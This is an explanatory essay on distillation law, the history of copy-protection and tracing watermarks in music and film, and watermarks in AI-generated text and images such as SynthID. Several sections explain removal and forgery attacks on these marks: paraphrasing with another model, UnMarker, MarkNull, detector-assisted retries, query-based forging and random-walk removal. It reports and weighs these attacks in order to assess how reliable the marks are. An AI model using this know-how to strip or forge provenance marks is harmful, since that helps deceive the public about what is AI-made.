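Copyright probably offers little protection against distillation. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, written by Hulse, Newby and colleagues for the law firm Fenwick in early 2025, explained that American courts and the Copyright Office had mostly refused copyright for AI output without enough human creativity. Saving a model's answers therefore may not infringe anything. Copyright protects expression, whereas a model is mainly a collection of numbers. The student is also hard to call a copy of the teacher, because its design can be entirely different.

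Doubt about whether copyright covers weights also affects models on customers' devices. The American ban on circumvention, which Denuvo is using against voices38, applies to locks on copyrighted works, which clearly include games. If a court decided that weights are not copyrighted, breaking their encryption might fall outside the ban unless the same lock also protected copyrighted software.

Contract law is more promising. Developers' terms of service usually forbid distillation, so a customer who does it has probably broken a contract. Hulse and colleagues were less sure what a court would award. It might order the customer to stop using the service, but the developer can already close the account. The developer would rather recover lost profits or stop the sale of the student model, and they weren't sure a court would grant either.

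A developer could also rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the law doesn't cover people who have permission to enter a system and then misuse the information there. A developer would probably have to show that it restricted access and that the distiller got in without permission. That should be easier to prove if the distiller used false identities or stolen passwords than if it was a paying customer that only broke the terms.

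Hulse and colleagues were more hopeful about patents, though their firm has an interest in recommending them. A patent could cover training a student model on a particular new kind of teacher model. They cited a study of patent cases between competitors, in which courts permanently banned the infringement in about four in five cases that reached an infringement verdict. But the patent owner would first have to prove which teacher the student had learned from, perhaps through a watermark that survives in the training data.

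Denuvo has a claim against voices38 but can't find out who that is. Anthropic says it knows which companies distilled its models, but it would have trouble enforcing a judgment. An American court could block a distilled model's sale in the United States, but it would have much less power over a company in China, or over copies of the weights already downloaded around the world.

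## What did watermarks on music and film achieve?

Denuvo has struggled to identify voices38 because a crack doesn't show who made it. Film studios have had more success with leaked preview copies, because forensic watermarks that differ from copy to copy have helped investigators trace some leaks to named people.

Record companies and studios also hoped that watermarks could prevent copying, but this use achieved much less than tracking copies after a theft. A player would check each file for a mark and block any file that carried one it shouldn't have. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks*, a paper on one such system, calls this "active content protection", as opposed to "passive post-theft tracking".

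### Marks that players obey

Encryption protects a film only until someone decrypts it. A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive even a recording made through the analog hole. The companies behind the DVD therefore planned to hide marks meaning "never copy" or "copy once only" in films and broadcasts, and to have every recorder obey them. *Copyright and DRM* explains how they meant to allow one copy but no more:

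1. The seller picks a random number X and puts it through a one-way function h, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The seller does this twice and hides the result, h(h(X)), in the video.
2. A recorder copies the marked video only if it receives X, and it writes only h(X) to the new disc.
3. A player applies the function to h(X), finds that the result matches the hidden mark, and plays the copy.
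4. Nobody can copy the copy, because nobody can work out X from h(X).

Watermark-based copy control works only if every device checks for the mark and enforces it, and nobody can remove the mark. False alarms also matter, because a player that wrongly detected a "never copy" mark in a video of a child's birthday party would not play it.

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, had similar plans for music players. According to *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, a player was apparently meant to reject a marked song if someone had compressed it, as people did to share music online. The song would probably contain a robust mark that survived compression and a fragile one that didn't, so the player could detect compression when only the robust mark remained.

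SDMI invited the public to break six of its technologies, four of them watermarks, between 15 September and 8 October 2000. For each watermark, entrants received a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different marked song. They had to make the mark in this last song undetectable without reducing the song's quality. SDMI didn't reveal how the marks worked, but entrants could use an online checker to learn whether a file had passed.

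Craver and colleagues got files past the checker for all four watermarks within the three weeks. One watermark consisted of faint echoes whose delays changed fifty times a second. The researchers worked out much of the pattern and found a patent describing a similar method, but their successful attack needed little of this knowledge. They measured how marking had changed the first song and reversed that change in the other. They defeated another watermark by shifting the song's pitch by about a quarter-tone, and a third by varying its timing by less than a thousandth of a second.

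The other two technologies remained unresolved because the checker for one never worked properly and SDMI supplied no music for the other. People also disputed whether some attacks had damaged the sound too much for expert listeners, although both attacks on the watermark defeated by the pitch shift passed SDMI's own listening test. But SDMI gave entrants less information and much less time than a real pirate would have had.

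Entrants who wanted a share of the small cash prize had to agree to keep their findings secret. Craver and colleagues turned down the prize so that they could publish. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that on 9 April 2001 SDMI's lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, warned them that they could face legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act if they disclosed their findings. He also cited the agreement they had clicked through to get the music. On 26 April their colleague Felten withdrew their talk with *Reading Between the Lines* (2001), a statement read to a workshop in Pittsburgh.

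The threat didn't keep the findings secret. Two days later, *Lessons from the SDMI Challenge* (Stalder, 2001) reprinted the paper on a mailing list, and the researchers presented *Reading between the lines* (2001) at a security conference in Washington that August.

### Why a public detector helps attackers

Suppose an attacker knows ten ways to alter a song slightly, and each has an independent 20% chance of hiding the watermark. An attacker with a detector can test them one at a time and has an 89% chance of finding one that works. Without a detector, the attacker must either pick one without knowing whether it works or apply all ten and probably spoil the sound.

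SDMI's checker gave entrants this kind of help. Any player that enforced the watermarks would do the same, because it either plays a file or blocks it. The industry couldn't keep such a detector secret because it had to sell one to every customer. Anyone who offers a public detector for AI-made pictures takes a similar risk.

Researchers looked for a kind of mark that anyone could detect but only the owner could insert. *Copyright and DRM* describes this as very hard to achieve, partly because anyone with a detector can keep making small changes to a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark.

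Some attacks work without access to a detector. Anderson's students developed a program called StirMark and tested it on watermarked pictures in 1998. It imitates the effect of printing a picture on a good printer and scanning it again, by stretching, shearing, shifting or rotating the picture by a random amount too small to notice. A detector that looks for a signal at particular points can miss it once those points have moved. StirMark defeated almost every watermarking scheme of the time and became a standard test for new ones.

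Another attack prevented detection without removing the mark. The company Digimarc searched the web for marked pictures on behalf of their owners. Someone could cut a marked picture into tiles and have a web page display them side by side. Visitors saw the whole picture, but the search program found only pieces too small for it to detect the mark.

### Cinavia

The Blu-ray industry later adopted a much tougher mark called Cinavia, hidden in a film's soundtrack. Its maker, Verance, had absorbed the company whose patent Craver and colleagues linked to SDMI's echo watermark. According to Samsung, the cinema version of the mark survives being filmed off the screen with a camcorder, and a Blu-ray player with Cinavia won't play a disc made from that recording. According to AnandTech's *Cinavia DRM*, the player mutes the sound of a pirated Blu-ray when it detects the mark on a disc that lacks the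 AACS encryption it should have.

The industry could impose Cinavia because manufacturers need a licence to make players for AACS discs. Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017) dates the requirement for all Blu-ray players to February 2012. But a device that plays only ordinary video files doesn't need that licence. AnandTech noted that people who wanted to play backups of their discs were choosing media players without Blu-ray certification. Those players had no Cinavia detector, so the mark had no effect even if it survived intact.

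Cinavia could silence a disc for someone who had bought a pirated copy by mistake, but a determined pirate could use a player that ignored the mark. Banknotes are a more promising use for this kind of mark. Euro notes contain one from Digimarc, and image editors such as Photoshop refuse to process pictures that include it. A software company loses few customers by refusing to help forgers, whereas many buyers find a media player more useful if it ignores Cinavia.

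### Tracing film leaks

Studios send awards voters preview copies of films, known as screeners. In September 2003 the major studios banned screeners because of piracy, but after protests they let Oscar voters have individually marked videocassettes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Screener Ends Up on the Internet*, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences asked its 5,803 voters to sign a promise not to lend or copy the tapes, and about 80% did. Anyone who broke the promise could face expulsion and legal action.

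That winter, *Something's Gotta Give* appeared online with visible and hidden marks from the tape sent to Carmine Caridi, an actor in *The Godfather: Part II*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement in Connection with Prohibited Release* (2004) reports that Caridi had passed about 60 films a year to an acquaintance, Russell Sprague, for at least three years. The FBI arrested Sprague on 22 January 2004, three months after the studios agreed to send out marked tapes. Nobody had stopped the two men earlier, probably because the watermark was new.

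In April the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) announced that Sprague had pleaded guilty to a copyright crime involving more than 200 screeners. The Academy expelled Caridi, and courts ordered him to pay two studios more than $600,000, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Former Academy Member Fined $600K* (2004). Caridi said he hadn't known that Sprague was putting the films online.

Tracing the leak couldn't remove the copies already in circulation. Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004) says that pirates in more than 21 countries made discs from Caridi's screener and two camcorder recordings.

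A watermark also identifies only the intended recipient, who may not be the leaker. In December 2015 investigators traced a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* to a screener meant for the producer Andrew Kosove. Global News' *Leaked ‘Hateful Eight’ screener traced to ‘Point Break’ producer* reports that a watermark identified him. Kosove said he had never touched the disc or known it was delivered, according to TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener to Alcon Executive*.

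Another leak that month shows how this can happen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lancaster Man Sentenced and Ordered to Pay More Than $1 Million* describes how William Morarity copied screeners, including *The Revenant*, without permission while working on a studio lot. He received eight months' home detention and had to pay $1.12 million. The announcement doesn't mention a watermark. If the screeners had been marked for their recipients, the marks would have identified those recipients, not Morarity.

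Screener leaks did become rarer. The writer Andy Baio, who has tracked them for years, found that in 2015 screeners of 33% of the Oscar-nominated films had leaked, down from a peak of 89% in 2003 and 2004 (Techdirt, *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*). By 2021 the share was below 10%, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*.

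Yet 34 of the 36 films nominated in 2015 had leaked in some form, and in 2021 pirates had high-quality copies of every nominee before the ceremony. A screener can leak months before any other good copy exists, so preventing that leak can delay piracy even if the film leaks later. A screener of *The Power of the Dog* leaked in September 2021, well before the film's December release. Techdirt therefore went too far in concluding that the studios' efforts had achieved nothing. But TorrentFreak thinks streaming premieres and shorter waits between cinema and home release probably reduced screener leaks more than protection did, since pirates had less need of screeners.

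### When recipients combine their copies

The Academy now streams films to its voters, and Akamai, which helps run the service, says every user gets a unique mark. In the method used, called A/B watermarking, the service keeps two slightly different versions of each short section of a film and sends each viewer a different sequence of them. Twenty sections allow more than a million sequences.

Two recipients can try to defeat this by comparing their copies, which is called collusion. Trappe, Wu and Liu define it as averaging or combining differently marked copies to disrupt the mark. For example:

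| Copy | Versions of eight sections |
|---|---|
| First recipient | A B A A B B A B |
| Second recipient | A A A B B A A B |
| Their mixed copy | A A A A B B A B |

The two copies differ in sections 2, 4 and 6, so the recipients can make a mixed copy by choosing either version of each. The mixed copy matches neither of theirs and might exactly match an innocent person's. But they can't find the marks in the other five sections, where their copies are the same.

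Traitor-tracing codes use the marks that colluders have in common to catch at least one of them. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, devised an efficient one, which Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues (2006), in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, explain in detail. Applied to A/B watermarking, it works like this:

1. For each section, the studio secretly picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1. Each recipient gets version B with probability p, and otherwise version A.
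2. When a leaked copy appears, the studio examines the sections in which it has version B. A recipient who also had B there gains √((1−p)/p) points, while one who had A loses √(p/(1−p)) points.
3. The studio accuses anyone whose total is above a set threshold.

If p is 0.1, a recipient whose copy has the same rare version as the leaked copy gains 3 points, and one whose copy doesn't loses a third of a point. An innocent person gains 3 points one time in ten and loses a third of a point the other nine times, which averages to zero. The colluders supplied every section of the leaked copy, so their totals tend to rise.

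The number of marked sections the studio needs is:

m = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up

Here c is the largest group of colluders the code must withstand, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing any particular innocent person. Because c is squared, doubling the number of colluders makes the code four times as long. Škorić and colleagues showed that about a fifth of Tardos's length is enough for typical uses, and put the capacity of video at about seven marks a minute. With ε at one in a billion, this gives:

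| Colluders | Marks needed (Tardos) | Video needed (Tardos) | Video needed with the shorter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210,000 | 500 hours | 100 hours |
| 20 | 840,000 | 2,000 hours | 400 hours |
| 40 | 3.36 million | 8,000 hours | 1,600 hours |

Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007) found still shorter codes. But Tardos proved that the length of any such code has to grow with the square of the number of colluders, so doubling the number of colluders quadruples the length however well the code is designed.

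A two-hour film has room for only about 840 marks, far too few to expose a group of ten. A group that keeps leaking is easier to catch because the studio can combine evidence from many films. At Caridi's rate of 60 films a year, ten people who always pooled their copies would leak about 120 hours of video in a year, enough for the shorter code to identify at least one of them.

The total number of recipients has much less effect on the code's length. With 10,000 times as many recipients, a studio could keep the overall risk of a false accusation the same by reducing ε from one in a million to one in ten billion, which would make the code only about 70% longer.

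### Secrecy, names and penalties

Caridi's tape had only his own mark, so investigators didn't need a collusion-resistant code to catch him. They had advantages that most sellers of music and film lack.

The studios kept the detector to themselves, so a leaker couldn't check whether a screener's hidden marks were gone. Such secrecy can help for years, as it did with colour copiers. In the 1980s Xerox and Canon began adding a pattern of tiny yellow dots to copies so that investigators could trace forgers. *Copyright and DRM* reports that the pattern became public in a Dutch court case in 2004, at least 14 years later. Volunteers then worked out the code, and software can now remove the dots.

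The studios also had only a few thousand recipients and knew all their names, so the Academy could ask for signed promises and question a suspect directly. A cinema audience is harder to trace. Fernandez (2025) notes in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that marks can reveal the cinema where someone recorded a film, and even the seat and time. But the seat identifies a person only if the cinema knows who sat there.

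Finally, the recipients had a lot to lose. If a voter thought there was a 1% chance of having to pay $600,000, the expected cost of lending out a screener would be $6,000, plus the risk of expulsion. Ordinary customers may react to such a threat by shopping elsewhere. Apple's iTunes shop put a mark identifying the buyer in its songs, while Amazon left its songs unmarked. Some people believed Apple's marks reduced sales because honest customers feared being sued.

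For live sport, tracing also has to be fast. Marking each viewer's stream on the server can add a noticeable delay, and fans don't want to see a goal later than other viewers do. This helped persuade the industry to recognise copied material directly instead. YouTube's Content ID, for example, compares uploads with a database of known works. It can block a copied broadcast that has no watermark, but it can't identify the subscriber who copied it.

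## How well do watermarks in AI outputs survive?

Watermarks in AI-made pictures often survive screenshots, compression and resharing, and those in AI-written text usually survive light editing. They survive deliberate attempts to remove them much less often. Researchers have stripped the watermark from most of the Google pictures they attacked, and having another AI model reword a passage usually hides a text watermark.

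Watermarks in AI outputs mostly do a simpler job than the marks in film screeners, which told a studio who had received a leaked copy. An AI developer generally wants to show only that its model made something. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's mark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation. The mark therefore can't deter anyone with the threat of being traced.

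A developer could instead keep a copy of everything its model produces and compare suspicious text with the archive. In *SoK*, a survey of AI watermarking, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) object that this takes a lot of storage, exposes private conversations and can't cover models that people run themselves. Other detectors look for features typical of AI output, such as phrases that models use often. Their rates of false alarms and misses rarely fall below one in a thousand, and OpenAI withdrew its detector for AI text because it was too inaccurate.

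### Hiding a mark in the choice of words

A picture has so many pixels that a program can slightly change many of them without anyone noticing. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that text has almost no room for such changes, because readers notice nearly any change to a sentence. Text watermarks therefore rely on choices that the model was going to make at random anyway.

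A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate a probability, and a random number settles which one it writes. After "By evening the sky was", a model might give "grey" 60% and "dark" 40%. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed using a secret key to produce the randomness:

1. The program combines the key with the last few words and calculates a number r, between 0 and 1, for each candidate.
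2. It raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the candidate's probability.
3. It writes the candidate with the highest result.

If r is 0.5 for "grey" and 0.7 for "dark", the results are 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "dark". The key gives different numbers after other words, and over many sentences the model still chooses "grey" 60% of the time. A reader without the key sees nothing unusual. Someone with the key can recalculate r for every word in a text. These numbers average 0.5 in human writing but are higher in marked text, because a high r made each word more likely to be chosen.

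John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a cruder method in 2023 that is easier to check by hand. At each position, the program uses the key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then raises the scores of the green words before the model chooses. Adding 2 to a green word's score multiplies its odds relative to a red word by 7.4, so an even choice between the two becomes about 88 to 12. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *SAMARK* that raising the scores changes how the model writes and can make the text worse, which Aaronson's approach was designed to avoid.

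The detector needs only the text and the key. It works out which words were green and calculates:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

Here T is the number of words, g is the number of green words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Unmarked text should have about γT green words by chance. The square root is the typical size of a random deviation from γT, so z is how many of these deviations g lies above γT.

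Suppose half the vocabulary is green for each word, and 130 of a text's 200 words are green. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so z is about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. If editing halves the excess, leaving 115 green words, z drops to about 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach. A university that accused every student whose essay scored 2.1 or more would accuse about 170 of every 10,000 honest students. The research institute Brookings considers even a 1% rate of false alarms too high for many practical uses, including education.

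A longer text can make up for the editing. With four times as many words and the same weakened signal, 460 out of 800 would be green, and z would be 4.2 again. The excess of green words grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the random deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

#### The SynthID tournament

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, pictures, video and sound. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the text version in May 2024. It follows Aaronson's principle but picks each word by a knockout tournament:

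1. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, so a likely word can enter more than once.
2. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for every round.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. The higher score goes through, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The winners meet again with their scores for the next round, until one word is left, and the model writes it.

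The detector recalculates the scores. A word that the model didn't choose by tournament has a 1 in about half the rounds, while tournament winners have a 1 in more of them.

Google compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses to see whether the watermark made answers worse. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the test covered nearly 20 million responses and that satisfaction didn't change.

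To comply with European Union rules, Anthropic adopted a watermark that uses a version of the same method. A help-desk article revealed its plans on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026), and Anthropic explained the method four days later. By November the watermark covered all its current models and several older ones.

### Text that can hardly carry a mark

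All these methods need the model to have more than one plausible next word. Under Aaronson's method, a chosen word with probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p). At a probability of 40%, the average is 0.71, well above the 0.5 of human writing. At 99%, it is 0.503, too close to 0.5 to help the detector much. In the SynthID tournament, a near-certain word fills nearly all the places in the draw and wins regardless of its scores.

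Factual passages contain many words that a model can't vary to carry a watermark, because only one name or date is correct. Computer code often has to be exact too, although Anthropic notes that comments in the code leave more freedom. If someone asks Claude to correct only the spelling in an essay, only the few words Claude changes can carry the watermark.

The green-list formula shows how much extra text a weaker signal requires. The shares of green words below are invented:

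| Text | Green words | Words needed for z = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 65% | 200 |
| The same prose after editing that halves the excess | 57.5% | 800 |
| Factual passage | 55% | 1,800 |
| Code with very little choice | 51.5% | 20,000 |

So a detector could recognise a one-page story but miss a program hundreds of lines long. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark their text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly they pick words.

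### What editing does

Replacing one word also damages the signal in the next few words. If the watermark marks each word using a key and the four preceding words, the detector can check a word correctly only if all five words are unchanged. Replacing a random share e of the words therefore leaves (1 − e)⁵ of the signal. Replacing 13% of the words, or 26 in 200, halves the signal and lowers the z-score from 4.2 to 2.1. Moving whole sentences does much less damage because most words still follow the same four words.

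Few people would replace every eighth word by hand, but an AI model can reword a page in seconds. Huo and colleagues tested watermarks against AI models that paraphrased entire paragraphs. Detectors set to falsely flag 1% of human texts found SynthID's text watermark in fewer than 30% of the paraphrased passages and the green-list watermark in between 30% and 70%.

Huo and colleagues were promoting their own alternative, which they report detecting in up to 90.2% of such passages. Their method ties the mark to the meaning of each sentence, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve. The model writes many versions of a sentence and keeps one whose meaning falls in a secret region. This requires generating about 47 times as much text as the green-list method, so a company would pay to generate dozens of discarded sentences for each one a customer reads.

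Anthropic doesn't claim that its mark can withstand this. It says light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but replacing every word will. It adds that text rewritten so thoroughly is arguably no longer AI-generated, which is reasonable if a person rewrote it but doesn't apply if another AI model did.

### Marks in pictures

Google DeepMind (2023) launched SynthID for pictures on 29 August 2023. It uses one neural network, the encoder, to make faint changes to a finished picture and another, the decoder, to check for them. Google trained the two together so that the decoder would recognise marked pictures and the marked pictures would look like the originals.

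Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any image model. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), the Google team's own account, reports that the encoder had marked more than ten billion pictures and video frames. The mark can also carry a short message, for example to distinguish one model's pictures from another's. OpenAI added SynthID to its pictures in May 2026.

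Gowal and colleagues considered attackers who want to remove a watermark, forge one, copy the system or extract its secrets. They concluded that perfect security was impossible and tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could, much as Microsoft did with the Xbox One.

In Google's own tests, SynthID survived everyday changes such as compression, cropping and colour filters better than competing watermarks. The tests used a version that Google supplies to partners, with detectors set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. That rate would be too high for some of the uses Gowal and colleagues expect, since they want detectors to check most of what people share online. A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag a million of them.

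The SynthID mark has also survived in real use. In the summer of 2026, a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms after he went into hospital in June. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark was still readable after people had taken screenshots and reshared them. One success can't show how often the mark survives, because nobody counts the fakes that lose it.

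Pictures, like factual text, can leave too little room for a watermark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that very simple or abstract pictures may not have enough detail to hold one, and that a small AI edit to a photo may not leave one.

### Attempts to remove the mark

Researchers at the University of Waterloo built UnMarker, a program that disrupts the kinds of patterns invisible watermarks have to use. It works without access to the detector or any knowledge of the watermark. The university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says UnMarker worked more than half the time on several systems, including SynthID. According to the United Nations University, it cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to about 21%.

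Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MarkNull*, tried nine attacks on SynthID, two of them their own. They used 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 model and asked Gemini after each attack whether it could still find the mark. They also scored how good the pictures looked afterwards. These are six of the nine:

| Kind of attack | Pictures that lost the mark | Quality score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
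| Simple rebuilding by a compression network | 0% | 4.07 |
| Rebuilding by an image-generating model | 100% | 3.66 |
| Rebuilding as the next frame of a video | 100% | 1.21 |
| UnMarker | 100% | 2.86 |
| Cao and colleagues' attack | 100% | 3.87 |
| Faster version of the same attack | 100% | 3.70 |

The three attacks missing from the table also succeeded on every picture. So SynthID withstood the mildest attack completely and failed against all the others, though some of those visibly damaged the pictures. The test used only 20 pictures, so an attack that succeeded on all of them could still have a true success rate as low as about 86%.

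The *MarkNull* results also qualify Waterloo's claim that UnMarker can remove any watermark. When Cao and colleagues tested UnMarker against eight research watermarks, an average of 92% of the hidden message could still be read correctly, compared with 50% from guessing. Their own attack reduced the average to 53%. They had an interest in showing that their method was better, but they ran UnMarker with its inventors' settings.

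These attacks cost little to run. Cao and colleagues measured more than 700 seconds per picture for UnMarker on a powerful Nvidia chip and half a second for the faster version of their own attack. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, that is about 39 cents a picture for UnMarker and 0.03 cents for the faster attack. The main expense is the one-off research, which is already complete.

#### Can Gemini's answers be trusted?

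Cao and colleagues relied on Gemini because Google hadn't published its detection code. Gemini is a chatbot that reports a detector's result, and it has sometimes reported the wrong one. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked it three times about a doctored photo that the White House had posted. Gemini first said the photo had marks of Google's AI, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI hadn't made it. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) found in July that Gemini could mix up the results of different checks in the same chat.

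Gemini can also recognise an AI-made picture without any mark. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), researchers rebuilt Gemini pictures to disable SynthID and removed the visible logo, but Gemini still identified every one as AI-made. The paper attributes this to flaws in the pictures' structure, which the rebuilding had probably made more obvious. Removing a mark may therefore leave other evidence behind. Cao and colleagues built a detector for their own attack that caught more than 90% of the attacked pictures for one research watermark, but it was worse at telling attacked pictures from untouched ones for other watermarks.

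A Gemini user who asks whether a picture is AI-made therefore can't always tell whether the answer comes from the watermark. In removal tests, Gemini might miss a watermark that is still there or flag a picture that has lost it. But random errors would be unlikely to produce the consistent pattern in Cao and colleagues' results, where one attack failed every time and eight always succeeded.

#### The April 2026 claim

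In April 2026, a software developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID from 200 Gemini pictures, and to be able to remove its marks or insert them into other pictures. In *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, a report for The Verge, Weatherbed, who hadn't tested the tool, writes that Aloshdenny admitted the method never deleted the mark entirely and at best made the detector fail. Google replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks".

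The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the detector can't find the mark in a picture, the mark has failed for that picture, even if traces of it remain. Google denied only that this happens systematically. But Aloshdenny published no independent measurement of how often the method works, so the claim adds little to the university results.

### Attackers with a detector

Google opened a SynthID checking service to journalists and other testers in 2025, and Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, dates its general release to 7 October 2026. Honest users can now easily check a suspicious picture, but anyone trying to remove the mark can also check whether an attempt worked, as entrants in SDMI's 2000 contest could with its online checker.

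Access to a detector matters most for attacks that work only some of the time. Suppose a propagandist needs 20 fake pictures and uses an attack that hides the mark in 79% of cases, as UnMarker reportedly did. The chance that all 20 escape detection on the first try is about 1%. But a propagandist who has a detector can check each picture, rework any that still show the mark, and publish only those that pass.

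Google can limit how many checks a user makes, as Gowal and colleagues suggest, but 20 pictures need very few checks. Other researchers are looking for watermarks with mathematical guarantees against removal. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proposes one designed to resist attackers who can submit pictures to the detector in batches.

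Anthropic has been more cautious with its text detector. As of November 2026, only approved organisations could use it, including regulators, fact-checkers, schools, independent researchers and companies that must check their own Claude output. Because access is restricted, people who reword Claude's text can't easily tell whether they have removed enough of the mark to avoid detection, but readers usually can't check an article for the mark either.

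### A proof that removal is possible

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, published in 2023, Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved that no watermark can withstand every attacker if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good an answer to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve the quality often enough, and a long series of such changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

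The attack follows from these assumptions. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the output is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the output is close to a random choice from all the good answers. Most of those must be unmarked, because otherwise the detector would constantly flag work that didn't come from the model. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or any knowledge of how the mark works. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues removed three text watermarks this way, including the green-list mark, with little loss of quality.

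They expect both assumptions to become more realistic as AI improves, since a good model can act as the judge. Judging an answer is also often easier than writing one, so a weaker model without a watermark might be able to remove the watermark from a stronger model's output.

But the proof doesn't limit how many steps an attacker needs in practice, and a mark that costs $50 per page to remove would still deter most people. The second assumption may also fail for some outputs, such as computer programs. Most small random changes to a working program break it, so there may be no chain of working versions connecting one solution to another.

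The attack in the proof also preserves only the quality of an answer, not its content. A student who wants any good essay on the French Revolution can accept whatever the random changes produce. But someone forging a photo of a particular politician in a particular room has to keep the face and the room the same, so fewer altered pictures are acceptable. In the tests on SynthID, the better attacks left the pictures looking nearly the same, which suggests that this restriction gives little protection in practice.

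Two computer scientists quoted in TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* drew different conclusions from earlier work on removing watermarks. Tom Goldstein, who helped invent the green-list watermark, accepted that sophisticated people would always evade detection and thought it was "OK to have a system that can only detect some things". Soheil Feizi suggested that people might have to get used to not being able to flag AI pictures reliably. The evidence fits Goldstein's position better for careless users, whose pictures and text keep their watermarks, and Feizi's better for skilled forgers.

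### Marks on human work

A false mark can do as much harm as a missing one, because it lets people dismiss a real photo as fake. This can happen by accident. Two weeks after the general release of Google's detector, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who had posted the pictures said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

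Someone can also get a genuine mark onto human work without attacking the watermarking system. SynthID marks pictures that Google's AI has edited as well as those it has created, so a real news photo may carry a valid mark after an AI tool retouches the sky. Claude marks its translations, even when a person wrote the original, because it chooses every word. In both cases the mark correctly shows that AI was involved, but a hasty reader may conclude that AI created the entire work.

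*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) describes a more deliberate forgery, in which adding a second watermark to a picture often erased or drowned out the first. Whoever marked the picture last could then plausibly claim to have made it. The forger must be able to run a watermark encoder, which gives companies a good reason to keep their encoders on their own servers.

An attacker can learn which words a text watermark's key favours by collecting the model's answers, much as distillation uses a model's answers to copy its abilities. Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that under $50 worth of queries was enough to both forge and remove several green-list watermarks, with average success above 80%.

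A watermark that survives ordinary editing can also survive edits that make the text harmful. Suppose a marked 200-word medical answer has 130 green words, and someone inserts "not" before the recommended treatment. That spoils the check on about five words, and z falls from 4.2 to about 4.1. The detector would still connect the text with the AI developer, although the advice is now the opposite of what its model generated. A fragile mark would prevent this, but ordinary copy-editing would destroy it too.

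### Models that people run themselves

Someone running an open-weight model can avoid the watermarks described above. The program that runs the model adds them, either when it picks a word or after it finishes a picture, and anyone with the weights can use a different program. In the original release of the image model Stable Diffusion, users could switch the watermark off by changing one line of code. Google planned to release its SynthID text code for other developers to use, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

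Developers can instead train the watermark into the model's weights. Stable Signature, for example, adjusts the last part of an image model, which turns its internal numbers into pixels, so that every picture comes out marked. Disabling the watermark then takes more skill, but the user can retrain or replace that part of the model. The finished pictures are also vulnerable. In Cao and colleagues' tests, seven different attacks reduced the accuracy of the hidden message recovered from Stable Signature's pictures to about that of guessing.

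Open-weight models also make watermarks on closed models' outputs less effective. Anyone with an open-weight model that doesn't watermark its outputs can run it on their own computer to reword Claude's text or regenerate an image marked with SynthID, without a company seeing the request. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so many people who want unmarked output can use them instead.

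### When did these marks fail?

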